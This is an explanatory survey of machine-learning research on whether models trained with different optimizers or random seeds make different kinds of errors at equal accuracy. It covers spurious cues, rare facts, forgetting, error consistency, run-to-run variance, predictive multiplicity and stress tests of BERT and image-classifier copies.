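When a unit adds to the score for the right-hand class, the high cluster pulls it up, the low cluster pulls it down, and both pull it to the right. As the unit turns toward the horizontal, it becomes about equally active on both clusters, and the vertical pulls nearly cancel. Under gradient descent, the rightward pull dominates and the unit ends up horizontal. The sign rule gives the small remaining vertical pull the same weight as the large horizontal one, so the unit ends up diagonal. For units that add to the score for the left-hand class, the sign rule's vertical steps alternate and cancel,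 so these units point straight left under either rule.

If we add up the votes, the gradient-descent network's output is proportional to x₁, and its boundary is the vertical line x₁ = 0. In the sign-rule network, a quarter of the units point along (1, 1), a quarter along (1, −1) and half along (−1, 0). Near the boundary in the upper half of the plane, the output is

¼(x₁ + x₂) − ½(−x₁) = ¼(3x₁ + x₂),

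and the lower half mirrors this, so the boundary is 3x₁ + |x₂| = 0. At the point (−0.05, 0.3), which is level with the high cluster in one of their experiments, gradient descent chooses the left-hand class. The sign rule chooses the right-hand class, as the best possible classifier would.

The proofs assume unlimited data and a simplified loss, but the pattern also appeared with full Adam, an ordinary loss and 5,000 training examples. At a comparable training loss, Adam's test accuracy was only 0.32 percentage points higher, although the two networks classified the whole region between their boundaries differently. Training in batches of 50 made Adam's boundary less bent.

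Vasudeva and colleagues trained one network with Adam and another with SGD, to the same loss, on images of handwritten digits with a colored patch that always matched the class. When they switched the colors at test time, the Adam network was 86% accurate and the SGD network was 66.6% accurate. The SGD network's predictions also matched a linear model's on 95.5% of the test images, compared with 84% for the Adam network.

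They then turned to four standard datasets with a misleading clue. In Waterbirds it is the background behind a bird, and in CelebA, where the task is to recognize blond hair, it is gender. In MultiNLI, where the model judges how two sentences relate, negation words often accompany contradictions. In CivilComments, mentions of demographic groups are associated with toxic comments. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on whichever combination of clue and correct answer the model handles worst. These are averages over four runs:

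| Dataset | Average accuracy, SGD | Average accuracy, Adam | Worst group, SGD | Worst group, Adam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 85.7% | 86.3% | 72.0% | 73.4% |
| CelebA | 93.7% | 94.1% | 67.6% | 68.2% |
| MultiNLI | 80.2% | 81.8% | 54.4% | 67.2% |
| CivilComments | 73.0% | 83.7% | 43.7% | 69.6% |

On the two image datasets, SGD and Adam have nearly the same average score, but their worst-group scores differ by less than the spread between runs. On CivilComments, the worst-group scores differ greatly, but so do the averages. MultiNLI comes closest to a difference in failure type at equal scores, with a gap of 12.8 points in the worst group and 1.6 points on average. Tuning may explain part of this, since Vasudeva and colleagues tried one learning rate (step size) for SGD on the language datasets and two for Adam.

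### Common and rare facts

Wang and colleagues found that the choice of optimizer affected accuracy more on rare items than on frequent ones. They trained a language model with 160 million weights to answer questions about more than 200,000 invented people. A few people appeared very often in the training data and most appeared rarely. SGD, Adam and Muon all quickly reached near-perfect accuracy on the people who appeared often. On the rare ones, Adam did better than SGD, and Muon did much better than Adam.

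One explanation treats some of a language model's weight matrices as a memory, in which each fact links a question vector to an answer vector. The gradient is then roughly a sum of these links, each weighted by how often its fact appears. If 20% of the facts make up 80% of the training data, a common fact appears 16 times as often as a rare one, and gradient descent at first strengthens its link about 16 times as fast. Muon equalizes the strengths of the links in its update, so it learns both facts at about the same rate.

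Wang and colleagues proved that in a one-layer model, when Muon has learned the fact it learns best almost perfectly, it has learned its worst fact nearly as well. Under gradient descent, the probability of the correct answer for the worst fact falls toward zero as the number of facts grows. The sign version of Adam can do as well as Muon or much worse, depending on how the network represents the facts. When they compared the optimizers at the same overall loss in this model, gradient descent still learned the facts much less evenly than Muon.

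Such a comparison isn't possible with the large model. Muon also trained better overall there. On ordinary web text, a similar model reached a validation loss of 3.57 with Muon and 3.92 with Adam, so some of Muon's advantage on rare people may come from faster learning in general. *Muon Outperforms Adam* and *The Rich and the Simple* both give plausible reasons why optimizers would produce different mistakes, but neither isolates the effect in realistic models with equal scores.

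### Comparisons at equal scores

Muon is hard to compare with other optimizers at equal scores. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) compared it with AdamW, a version of Adam that applies weight decay separately from the gradient step. Muon had the lower test loss in all 20 comparisons, which covered language and image models and started each pair from matching weights. In *When and Why Muon Wins* (2026), Muon and SGD with momentum (a running average of past gradients) both reached about 91.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10, but on a language model with 1.34 billion weights, the final validation loss was 3.22 for Muon and 6.22 for SGD. The CIFAR-10 pair would suit a comparison of errors, but the benchmark measured loss and accuracy.

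The same problem affects tests of robustness. *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (2026) reports that Muon-trained models handle corrupted images and text better. To show that this robustness is separate from accuracy on clean inputs, the comparison would need models with equal clean accuracy.

*Explanation Selection in Abductive Learning* (2026) compared networks trained with Adam and SGD on the same objective. The networks had to label 1,024 images, but the training data gave only counts over groups of images. Many labelings fit the same counts because a count doesn't identify which images it includes. From 32 starting networks, Adam met all 256 counts every time and SGD did so 28 times. In all 28 pairs where both succeeded, the two networks labeled the images differently, disagreeing on a median of 90. The more training images a model mislabeled, the further its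 test accuracy fell below that of a model trained on the true labels.

Disagreement on 90 of 1,024 images is a rate of about 9%. On a different task, Summers and Dinneen produced about that much disagreement by changing one bit of one starting weight. To attribute a difference to the optimizer, an experiment also has to measure how much repeated runs with the same optimizer differ.

In *Same Error, Different Function*, Cortesi, Crippa and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for financial forecasts. Their models predict how much an S&P 500 stock's price will fluctuate the next day, using data from the previous 100 days. They combined four kinds of network with three optimizers (SGD, Adam and Muon), tuned each of the 12 pairings separately, and trained each one 13 times. The test set had 564,795 observations.

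The scores were close, with average error ranging from 0.575 to 0.591 of the target's variance. After correction for multiple testing, only 7 of the 66 comparisons between pairings showed a clear difference. Some pairings varied a lot between runs, so the other 59 may include differences the test missed. In a stricter test, scores were equivalent to within 0.005 in 31 of the 66 comparisons.

To measure how far two models f and g differ, Cortesi and colleagues used the typical gap between their predictions on the same N observations:

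D(f, g) = √[ (1/N) Σ (f(xᵢ) − g(xᵢ))² ].

They divided the distance between two optimizers by the distance between repeated runs of whichever optimizer varied more. A ratio above 1 means changing the optimizer changed the predictions more than rerunning either one did. They did this for the 13 ordinary runs, which had different starting weights and data orders, and for a separate set of runs in which the optimizers shared three sets of starting weights and one data order. Each cell below gives the ratio for the ordinary runs first, then the ratio for the shared-start runs.

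| Network | SGD and Adam | SGD and Muon | Adam and Muon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 1.02 / 3.34 | 1.12 / 4.46 | 1.35 / 7.77 |
| Convolutional network | 0.98 / 2.41 | 1.03 / 1.98 | 1.22 / 1.80 |
| LSTM | 0.84 / 5.30 | 0.94 / 1.69 | 1.33 / 1.31 |
| Transformer | 1.30 / 1.72 | 1.12 / 1.56 | 1.08 / 1.01 |

When the runs shared starting weights, 11 of the 12 comparisons had ratios between 1.3 and 7.8. The exception was the comparison of Adam and Muon on the transformer, where changing the optimizer had no more effect than changing the starting weights. In the ordinary runs, many ratios were close to 1, and only four were clearly above it.

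A large ratio can result from a small distance between repeated runs. For the multilayer perceptron, the distance between Adam and Muon was almost the same in both experiments, 0.054 and 0.055. The ratio rose from 1.35 to 7.77 because the distance between repeated runs fell from 0.040 to 0.007, probably because those runs shared a data order in the second experiment. The optimizer's effect is therefore large compared with that of the starting weights alone, but often modest compared with that of everything that normally changes when a developer retrains a model.

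The models also made mostly the same errors. In the shared-start experiment, the correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.986 to 0.999. Daily volatility is noisy, and no model can foresee most sudden jumps. The noise also makes it easy for models to tie, because many different functions fit such data about equally well. A simple linear model had a lower error than any of the networks.

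The small differences still had practical effects. Each day, Cortesi and colleagues sorted stocks into five groups by predicted volatility. For the most volatile group, two multilayer perceptrons gave similar returns for the risk taken, but one replaced 16.3% of the portfolio each day and the other 10.5%. This calculation included years from the training data. The gap shows that the models lead to different trading decisions, but it doesn't establish that they fail in different ways, because the researchers did not compare errors by kind of stock or market condition.

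### Step size as part of the optimizer

Cortesi and colleagues kept each optimizer's tuned learning rate, weight decay and training length, so their experiment compares optimizers together with their settings. A further test suggests that these settings matter a lot. The researchers continued training a multilayer perceptron with SGD, either unchanged or with a step size ten times smaller. The smaller steps let training reach a sharper region, where the largest curvature rose to about 85, compared with 29 in the unchanged run, and the training loss fell further.

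The loss L(w) = ½cw² shows how step size can limit curvature. Each step of gradient descent with step size η multiplies w by 1 − ηc. If the curvature c is greater than 2/η, w grows in magnitude at each step, so training cannot settle at the minimum. With smaller steps, training can settle at sharper minima. The limit is less exact for real networks, and the runs with Adam and Muon gave mixed results.

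After 20 more passes through the data, the predictions of the small-step and unchanged runs differed by 0.055. In the shared-start experiment, SGD and Adam differed by 0.059 for the same kind of network, so changing the step size alone had almost as large an effect as changing the optimizer.

### What a model forgets

Optimizers may also affect which abilities a model loses when it learns something new. Pascanu and colleagues argue that researchers should choose optimizers for the kind of solution they produce as well as for speed. In one small experiment, they used SGD, AdamW and Shampoo to train networks on three versions of a handwritten-digit task in sequence, each with the pixels shuffled differently. Unlike the other two optimizers, Shampoo takes into account how changing one weight affects the gradients of others. All three networks started from the same weights and stopped training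 on each task at their lowest test error. After the third task, the network trained with Shampoo had the highest average accuracy across all three tasks because it had forgotten less of what it learned earlier.

In another experiment, a network learned pairs of digits one after another. With Adam, it was accurate only on the last pair, and lowering the learning rate did not help. Shampoo preserved some accuracy on the earlier pairs.

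Pascanu and colleagues discuss the objection that developers could get the same effects by changing the model instead of the optimizer. For example, developers could write each positive weight as θ = φ² and train φ by gradient descent. With very small steps, θ then changes at the rate −4θ·∂L/∂θ, so a weight of 0.01 moves a hundredth as fast as a weight of 1 with the same gradient. Small weights therefore tend to stay small, and developers can remove many of them later. An optimizer that multiplies each gradient by the size of its weight has the same effect without changing the model. Pascanu and colleagues accept this equivalence but point out that people who fine-tune a large existing model can usually change only the optimizer. They also consider the objection that models should learn useful properties from data, and reply that every training method favors some solutions.

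In *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026) pretrained small GPT-2 models with AdamW or Muon, then fine-tuned them with different optimizers on mathematics, instructions or code. For each optimizer, they tried a range of learning rates and saved models during training so they could compare models that had learned the new task equally well. In every case, fine-tuning with the pretraining optimizer best preserved performance on the original text. Models fine-tuned with SGD could learn the new tasks reasonably well but forgot much more. Llama-2-7B, a larger model pretrained with AdamW, also forgot least when fine-tuned on mathematics with AdamW.

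This comes closer than most of the other evidence to showing different failures at equal scores, because models with the same loss on the new task differ in how much they have forgotten. However, the measure of forgetting for GPT-2 is average loss over general text, which does not show which facts or skills suffered.

Liu and colleagues explain the result by the curvature of the loss around the pretrained model. Near a minimum, a small weight change Δ raises the old loss by about ½ΔᵀHΔ, where H is the matrix of curvatures. If the curvature is 100 in one direction and 1 in another, a change of 0.1 raises the loss by 0.5 in the first direction and by 0.005 in the second. They argue that pretraining with a given optimizer shapes the curvature so that later steps from the same optimizer raise the old loss less. Their proof relies on simplifying assumptions.

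*Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (Qu, Huang and Horvath, 2026) also found that switching from Adam to Muon for fine-tuning hurts performance, and that stronger updates hurt it more. The gap between the optimizers narrowed with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed.

Muon is not better at everything, even when the same optimizer is used throughout. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, its advantage from pretraining could disappear after fine-tuning on mathematics. Based on a test with artificial language, they suggest that Muon tends to memorize examples and may be slower to learn general patterns from little data. The same tendency to memorize could also explain its strength on rare facts. In *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026), a small transformer learned several related cyclic patterns. When trained with SGD, it picked up the structure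 they shared, but with Muon it seemed to learn them separately in different parts of the network. It also seemed to miss the similarity with Adam and AdamW.

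## On ordinary test data, do runs differ in kind or only by chance?

Summers and Dinneen's image classifiers disagreed on about a tenth of the test images, although they differed only by chance events in training. Each run may have developed its own weaknesses, such as being poor at birds or at trucks. Or the same images may be difficult for every run, with chance determining which of them each run gets right. On ordinary test data, the best evidence favors the second explanation.

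### Measuring shared errors

The simplest way to compare two classifiers is to measure their disagreement, the share of test items to which they give different labels:

disagreement = (1/N) Σ [f(xᵢ; w₁) ≠ f(xᵢ; w₂)]

The bracket counts as 1 if the labels differ and 0 if they match. Weak models have more room to disagree than strong ones, so the number means little without their accuracies. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, correct for this with a measure called error consistency. It considers only whether each answer is right or wrong. Let c_obs be the share of items on which both models are right or both are wrong. If models with accuracies p₁ and p₂ made unrelated errors, this share would be

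c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂),

and error consistency is the excess over this, scaled so that the maximum is 1:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

Here is an invented example with 1,000 images in ten classes:

| | Model 2 right | Model 2 wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 right | 860 | 40 | 900 |
| Model 1 wrong | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

The models are both right or both wrong on 920 images, so c_obs is 0.92. If their errors were independent, the expected value would be 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so κ = 0.10/0.18 ≈ 0.56. Suppose they choose different wrong labels on 25 of the 60 images both get wrong. They then disagree on 40 + 40 + 25 = 105 images, or 10.5%, which is about the rate Summers and Dinneen measured. Two models can therefore disagree on about a tenth of all images and still share 60 of the 100 errors each makes.

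In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025) interpret κ for two models with equal accuracy as the share of items on which the second model would have to copy the first one's result, right or wrong, if its other results were random. This interpretation fails when the accuracies differ. For example, κ is zero between a model with a perfect score and any imperfect model. Estimates of κ are also noisy. In their simulations, the 95% confidence interval was still about 0.2 wide with 400 test items.

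Error consistency, like a count of disagreements, does not identify failure types. Models A and B from the negation example match on 90.5% of the sentences, exactly the rate expected by chance, so κ is zero. For A and C, which have no failure type, κ is about −0.05.

### Why separate runs disagree

Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, studied how disagreement between models relates to the loss landscape. They trained image classifiers of three sizes on CIFAR-10, with accuracies of 64%, 71% and 90%. They compared models trained from separate starting weights with snapshots from a single run, and with slightly altered copies of a finished model, made for instance by moving its weights in a random direction.

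Snapshots from the same run made similar predictions, and so did the altered models, even when their weights were far apart. Models from separate starting weights disagreed much more. Fort and colleagues conclude that each starting point leads to a different function, while exploring around one solution mostly yields variations of the same function. They also connected separate solutions by curved paths of low loss, along which accuracy stayed nearly constant but the predictions changed.

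They calculated how much two models would disagree if their predictions were unrelated apart from their accuracies a₁ and a₂. With C classes, the rate is

a₁(1 − a₂) + a₂(1 − a₁) + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)(C − 2)/(C − 1).

The first two terms cover items that only one model gets right, and the last covers items that both get wrong with different labels. For two models with 90% accuracy and ten classes, the rate is 18.9%. Fort and colleagues' separate runs stayed below this limit, and Summers and Dinneen's rate of 10.7% is just over half of it.

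Disagreement also explains why it helps to average the outputs of several networks. For squared error, the loss of the average output equals the average loss minus the variance of the outputs, so networks that all make the same error gain nothing from averaging. If the correct output is 1 and two networks give 0.6 and 1.0, their losses are 0.16 and 0, or 0.08 on average. Their mean output is 0.8, which has a loss of 0.04, and the variance is the other 0.04. *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion* (2023) extends this decomposition to a wide range of losses, replacing the variance with a diversity term that is never negative when the loss is convex.

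### Sixty thousand runs of one recipe

Fort and colleagues showed that runs give different answers, but not whether some runs are better than others or have particular weaknesses. Jordan (2023) tested this on a much larger scale in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*. He trained a nine-layer classifier on CIFAR-10 for 4, 16 or 64 passes through the data, 60,000 times each, changing only the random choices between runs. He also tested 60,000 untrained networks.

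After 64 passes, the models averaged 94.42% on the 10,000 test images. The best run beat the worst by 1.4 percentage points, and some runs exceeded 95%. To find out whether the high-scoring runs were really better, Jordan split the test set in half. The run with the highest score on the first half was no better than average on the second, and the top quarter of runs on the first half were only 0.02 points above average on the second. But when training was short, runs that did well on one half tended to do well on the other.

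Jordan then asked whether errors on individual images are independent across runs. If they are, knowing that a run got one image wrong doesn't help to predict whether it got another wrong. In his example, 36.2% of runs classified one image correctly and 60.7% classified another correctly. If the errors were independent, 21.97% of runs (0.362 × 0.607) should get both right. The observed share was 21.83%, a difference well within chance. Of the almost 50 million pairs of images in the test set, only five, all of similar-looking images, departed from independence by more than two percentage points.

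Independence also predicts how much the score should vary. Let εᵢ be the share of runs that get image i wrong. Each image then acts like a biased coin with variance εᵢ(1 − εᵢ), and the variance of the test score is

(1/n²) Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ).

If independence held, the standard deviation would be 0.145 points for the models trained for 64 passes, and Jordan observed 0.149. For the models trained for 4 passes, it would be 0.22 points, but Jordan observed 0.56, so independence holds only after long training.

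This independence is between errors on different images across many runs, so two runs can still share most of their errors. A standard deviation of 0.145 points implies that εᵢ(1 − εᵢ) averages about 0.021. Exactly one of two runs is wrong on twice that share of images, or about 4.2%. With an error rate of 5.58%, two runs therefore share about 62% of their errors and have a κ of about 0.6. The runs fail mostly on the same difficult images, and their remaining differences look like independent chance on each image.

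### How much true accuracy varies

A finite test set makes runs look more different than they are, because each run has good or bad luck on these particular images. Distribution-wise variance is what remains after removing this luck. It is the variance between runs of the accuracy they would have on unlimited new data from the same source. Jordan proves that the following quantity estimates it without bias:

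σ² = n/(n − 1) × [ variance of the test score − (1/n²) Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ) ].

The variance of an average comes from the variances of the single items and the covariances between items. The formula subtracts the part due to single items, which leaves the average covariance over all pairs of different items. If the errors are independent, this average covariance is zero.

The rounded figures for 64 passes give a true standard deviation of √(0.149² − 0.145²) ≈ 0.034 points. Jordan's exact figure is 0.033. The true accuracies of two runs therefore typically differ by about 0.05 points, or five images in 10,000. Jordan found almost the same standard deviation, 0.034 points, across 1,000 classifiers trained on ImageNet. After only 4 passes on CIFAR-10, the true standard deviation was 0.52 points.

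Some training recipes produce runs that differ in quality. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of the language model BERT 1,000 times each to judge whether two sentences have the same meaning. The true standard deviation across runs was 0.21 points for the smaller model and 2.08 for the larger. On CIFAR-10, doubling the step size from its best value raised the true variance about fivefold. In these cases, luck on the test set explains less of the difference in scores, so it makes sense to train several times and choose the best run.

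Two training recipes with the same average score can also differ in how much their runs vary. Jordan lowered average accuracy to 87.5% either by removing data augmentation or by removing 80% of the training data. The variance between runs was more than 3.5 times as high without augmentation as with less data. Combining many networks raised accuracy to 91.2% for those trained without augmentation and 89.8% for those trained on less data, so more of the error without augmentation came from chance differences that averaging could remove.

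### Predicting the variation from calibration

Jordan traces the variation in test scores between runs of nearly equal quality to a property that Jiang and colleagues found in 2021. In practice, about 30% of the images that 30% of runs label "cat" are cats. A training procedure is class-wise calibrated if this holds for every class and every percentage.

For a task with two classes, calibration leads to a simple formula. Take 100 images that 30% of runs label "cat" and 70% label "not cat". Thirty of them are cats, and 70% of runs get each of these wrong. The other 70 are not cats, and 30% of runs get each of these wrong. A typical run therefore makes 30 × 0.7 + 70 × 0.3 = 42 errors, an error rate of 0.42. The variance for each image is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, exactly half the error rate. The same calculation with any share q gives an error rate of 2q(1 − q) and a variance of q(1 − q). Averaged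 over n independent items, this becomes

variance of the test score ≈ error rate / (2n).

With a 5% error rate and 10,000 items, the variance in error rate between runs is 0.05/20,000 = 0.0000025, so the standard deviation is about 0.16 percentage points. A developer can calculate this from a single run. A 0.2-point gap between two such runs is unremarkable, since the standard deviation of the difference is 0.22 points.

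Jordan tested the formula on all 511 ways of dividing the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups. It explained 99.6% of the differences between these tasks in how much error varied from run to run. The usual binomial formula, error × (1 − error)/n, gives nearly twice the variance when errors are rare, because it treats every item as equally difficult. For k classes, Jordan proves only a lower bound of error/(nk).

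Calibration also predicts how often two runs disagree. In the example, one run outputs "cat" and the other "not cat" with probability 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, which equals the error rate. Jiang and colleagues observed this equality in trained networks, and Summers and Dinneen's results fit it well, with about 10% errors and 10.7% disagreement. We would expect calibrated runs to disagree this often, so this amount of disagreement isn't evidence that they have distinct weaknesses.

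But calibration does not guarantee that the runs have equal quality, because the full formula has a second term for the distribution-wise variance, which calibration does not limit. Jordan measured this term separately and found that it is small. It is also still unclear why trained networks are calibrated.

### What a stable average can hide

Runs can have the same true accuracy and still fail in different ways. Suppose half the runs of a recipe behave like model A from the negation example and half like model B. B makes more errors on negations but fewer on other sentences, so both kinds are 95% accurate and the distribution-wise variance is zero. Jordan's figure of 0.033 points therefore cannot by itself rule out such a difference between runs.

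Jordan's comparison of image pairs is stronger evidence because it would reveal such a split. In the mixture of A and B, 52.5% of runs get each negated sentence wrong. If these errors were independent, 28% of runs would be wrong on both sentences in a pair, but about 50% are, because B-type runs fail on both. A gap this large would appear in every pair of negated sentences. Jordan found gaps of two points or more in only five pairs of images, so his CIFAR-10 runs did not divide into groups that pass or fail whole categories of test images.

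Both checks could still miss weaker shared variation. Jordan (2024) proves in the conference version of the paper that distribution-wise variance equals the average covariance between errors on two randomly drawn items. Pairs from a small subgroup contribute little to this average. If a subgroup makes up 1% of the data, both items come from it in only about one of every 10,000 pairs.

Suppose accuracy on such a subgroup, 1% of the test data, has a true standard deviation of 3.3 points between runs, and accuracy on all other data is constant. Overall accuracy then has a standard deviation of 0.01 × 3.3 = 0.033 points, which is Jordan's estimate. The covariance within the subgroup is 0.033² ≈ 0.001, so each pair departs from independence by about 0.1 points, far below the two-point threshold. A difference of several points on a rare kind of input could matter to users, but neither result would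 show it.

The remedy is to apply the estimator using only the subgroup's items and scores. With 100 two-class items and a 5% error rate, chance alone produces a standard deviation of about 1.6 points across runs. A true standard deviation of 3.3 points would raise the total to about 3.7, which repeated runs could detect. A subgroup that looks suspicious after a search through many categories needs confirmation on new items.

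Jordan's main result covers only one SGD recipe on small photographs of ten kinds of object, so it does not show whether two optimizers produce different weaknesses. A test set also cannot reveal failures on inputs it does not contain, and Jordan found much larger true differences between runs on data unlike the training data.

### Chance and the individual

Even if runs differ only by chance, the differences matter to a person whose loan or bail depends on a model's prediction. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019) measures how much predictions depend on the choice among nearly equally accurate models. It compares a baseline model h₀ with every model of the same type whose error rate is at most ε higher. Ambiguity is the share of people whose prediction would change under at least one of these models. Discrepancy is the largest share of predictions that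 would change if a single one of these models replaced the baseline.

Suppose three models compete with a baseline, and each reverses its predictions for a different 10 people out of 100. Discrepancy, the largest share of predictions reversed by any single model, is 10%. Ambiguity, the share reversed by at least one model, is 30%. Two models can give different yes-or-no answers only where one of them is wrong, so discrepancy can never exceed 2 × (baseline error rate) + ε, where ε is the most by which a competing model's error rate may exceed the baseline's. This limit is lower when the baseline is more accurate.

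Marx and colleagues applied the measures to eight datasets on reoffending and court appearances in the United States. On one dataset, the best linear model predicted rearrest with an error rate of 32.7%. Among models within one percentage point of it, discrepancy was 17% and ambiguity was 44%. Across all eight, ambiguity ranged from 4% to 53%.

These figures come from a search through all linear models for the ones that conflict most, so they describe what is possible, not what retraining usually produces. When the researchers instead fitted 1,100 models with a standard method and varied only its settings, ambiguity fell to 10% and discrepancy to 7%. But *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (2021) reports that neural networks that differ only by their random seed also often disagree about individual cases.

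Ambiguity can affect some groups more than others. For predictions of violent reoffending, Marx and colleagues found an ambiguity of 72.9% for African Americans and 37.2% for white people. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022), which examined models that predict the probability of rearrest, found an ambiguity of 39% for African Americans, 49% for white people and 98% for Hispanic people. The most affected group thus depends on the task and the measure, and an overall figure can hide the differences between groups.

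Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022), in *Model Multiplicity*, argue that this weakens the justification for an adverse decision. If an equally accurate model would have approved a loan, accuracy cannot explain why the lender used the one that refused it. They also see advantages, because developers can choose the fairest of several equally accurate models, and an applicant whom one lender wrongly rejects may succeed with another whose model makes different errors.

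### Errors that separately built models share

The second advantage requires models to make different errors, but even models with different designs often make similar ones. Geirhos and colleagues tested sixteen ImageNet-trained image classifiers, mostly on altered pictures such as line drawings and silhouettes. The classifiers' errors were more consistent with each other than people's were. The highest κ, 0.793, was between two networks from different design families, one with 18 layers and the other with 121. That figure comes from only 160 images, so the exact value is uncertain.

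For language models, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. They used multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards:

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

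Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more often. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even after the researchers accounted for company and design. Kim and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Goel and colleagues that used a different measure and also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

Random guessing is an easy baseline to exceed, however. Test writers design some wrong answers to be tempting, and these would attract many models. A mistake in the answer key would also make models agree on an answer marked wrong, especially accurate models, because they would choose the correct one. The agreement is real, but shared misconceptions may explain only part of it.

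Newer models show the same pattern. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. Weak models in the vote explain only some of that gap, because a majority vote of 15 models that were each right 70% of the time would be right about 95% of the time if their errors were independent.

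Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the quarter of applicants it ranks highest. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. This is not a rate of wrongful rejection, because some of these applicants were probably unsuited to the job. But it shows that 20 firms using different models give applicants far fewer than 20 separate chances.

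## How far do equal-scoring models diverge on rare and shifted inputs?

On ordinary test data, a good training recipe produces models with nearly the same true accuracy, and most of their disagreements appear to be due to chance. But ordinary test sets contain few rare inputs and no unfamiliar ones, so researchers have also stress-tested groups of these models on both kinds. In those tests, the gaps between models range from a fraction of a percentage point on some sets of photographs to more than 60 points on some kinds of sentence.

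### One hundred copies of BERT

*BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019) fine-tuned BERT 100 times on MultiNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. All the copies started from the same pretrained BERT and differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of a small classifier on top.

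On 9,815 ordinary test pairs, the copies were between 83.6% and 84.8% accurate. On average, two copies gave the same answer on 93.1% of the pairs. All 100 copies were right on 6,526 pairs, and all were wrong on 526.

McCoy and colleagues then used HANS, which tests whether a model relies on shortcuts it could have learned from MultiNLI. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. This gives the right answer for "The judge thanked the actor yesterday" and "The judge thanked the actor", but the wrong one for "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs like the second, which swap the subject and the object, accuracy ranged from 0.0% to 66.2%.

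HANS has five kinds of pair on which the word-overlap shortcut gives the wrong answer:

| First sentence | Second sentence, which does not follow | Lowest accuracy | Highest | Mean | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor visited the lawyer. | The lawyer visited the doctor. | 0% | 66% | 19% | 17 |
| The tourist by the manager saw the artists. | The artists saw the manager. | 4% | 76% | 41% | 18 |
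| The actors saw the author who the judge advised. | The author saw the judge. | 9% | 67% | 33% | 14 |
| The doctors saw the athlete and the judge. | The athlete saw the judge. | 12% | 72% | 45% | 15 |
| The student was stopped by the doctor. | The student stopped the doctor. | 0% | 4% | 1% | 1 |

Chance errors on individual test items cannot explain the spread in scores on swapped sentences. If the copies were equally good and made independent errors, their scores would have a standard deviation of 17 points only if the test had about five pairs, and HANS has far more. The better copies also did not reject every pair, since every copy was right at least 93% of the time when the second sentence used only words from the first and followed from it.

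Some copies nearly always fail on swapped sentences, while others with the same score on ordinary inputs get most of them right. But every copy fails on the passive sentences in the last row, so retraining with a new seed would not help with those.

McCoy and colleagues suspected that the copies had settled in different local minima, but they did not examine the loss landscape.

### Repeating the pretraining

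In 2020, D'Amour and colleagues repeated this experiment with a larger BERT and also varied the pretraining seed. They pretrained five models and fine-tuned each 20 times. On each of the two ordinary MultiNLI test sets, the scores of the 100 models spanned about one percentage point. The scores again varied much more on HANS, and also on most of the stress tests that Naik and colleagues published in 2018, which add spelling errors or irrelevant phrases such as "and true is true".

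To see whether the pretraining seed mattered, D'Amour and colleagues divided the variance between the five groups by the variance within them. This ratio should be around 1 if the pretraining seed has no effect. It was about 5 on HANS and close to 20 on a test with added negations. But it was also about 20 on one of the two ordinary test sets, so the five pretrained models also differed slightly in ordinary accuracy.

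The same pretrained models differed widely in how much they relied on gender stereotypes. In one task, the model has to decide which person in a sentence a pronoun refers to. The grammar is enough to settle this, but a model can also guess from whether the person's job is more common among men or women. D'Amour and colleagues measured how much changing the pronoun's gender changed each model's answer for each job, then correlated this with the real share of women in that job. All 100 models scored between 96.0% and 96.5% on the ordinary task, but the correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Earlier research had found a similar spread, from 0.31 to 0.55, among entirely different types of model.

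### Altered photographs

D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, changing only the seed. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger model that Google had pretrained on 300 million images. They stress-tested both models on ImageNet-C, which applies corruptions such as blur to the ordinary test images, and ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual settings and positions. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in percentage points.

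| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Low contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The larger model, BiT, is much more accurate than ResNet-50 on every stress test, but its copies do not always vary less. On low-contrast images, BiT's standard deviation is more than twice ResNet-50's.

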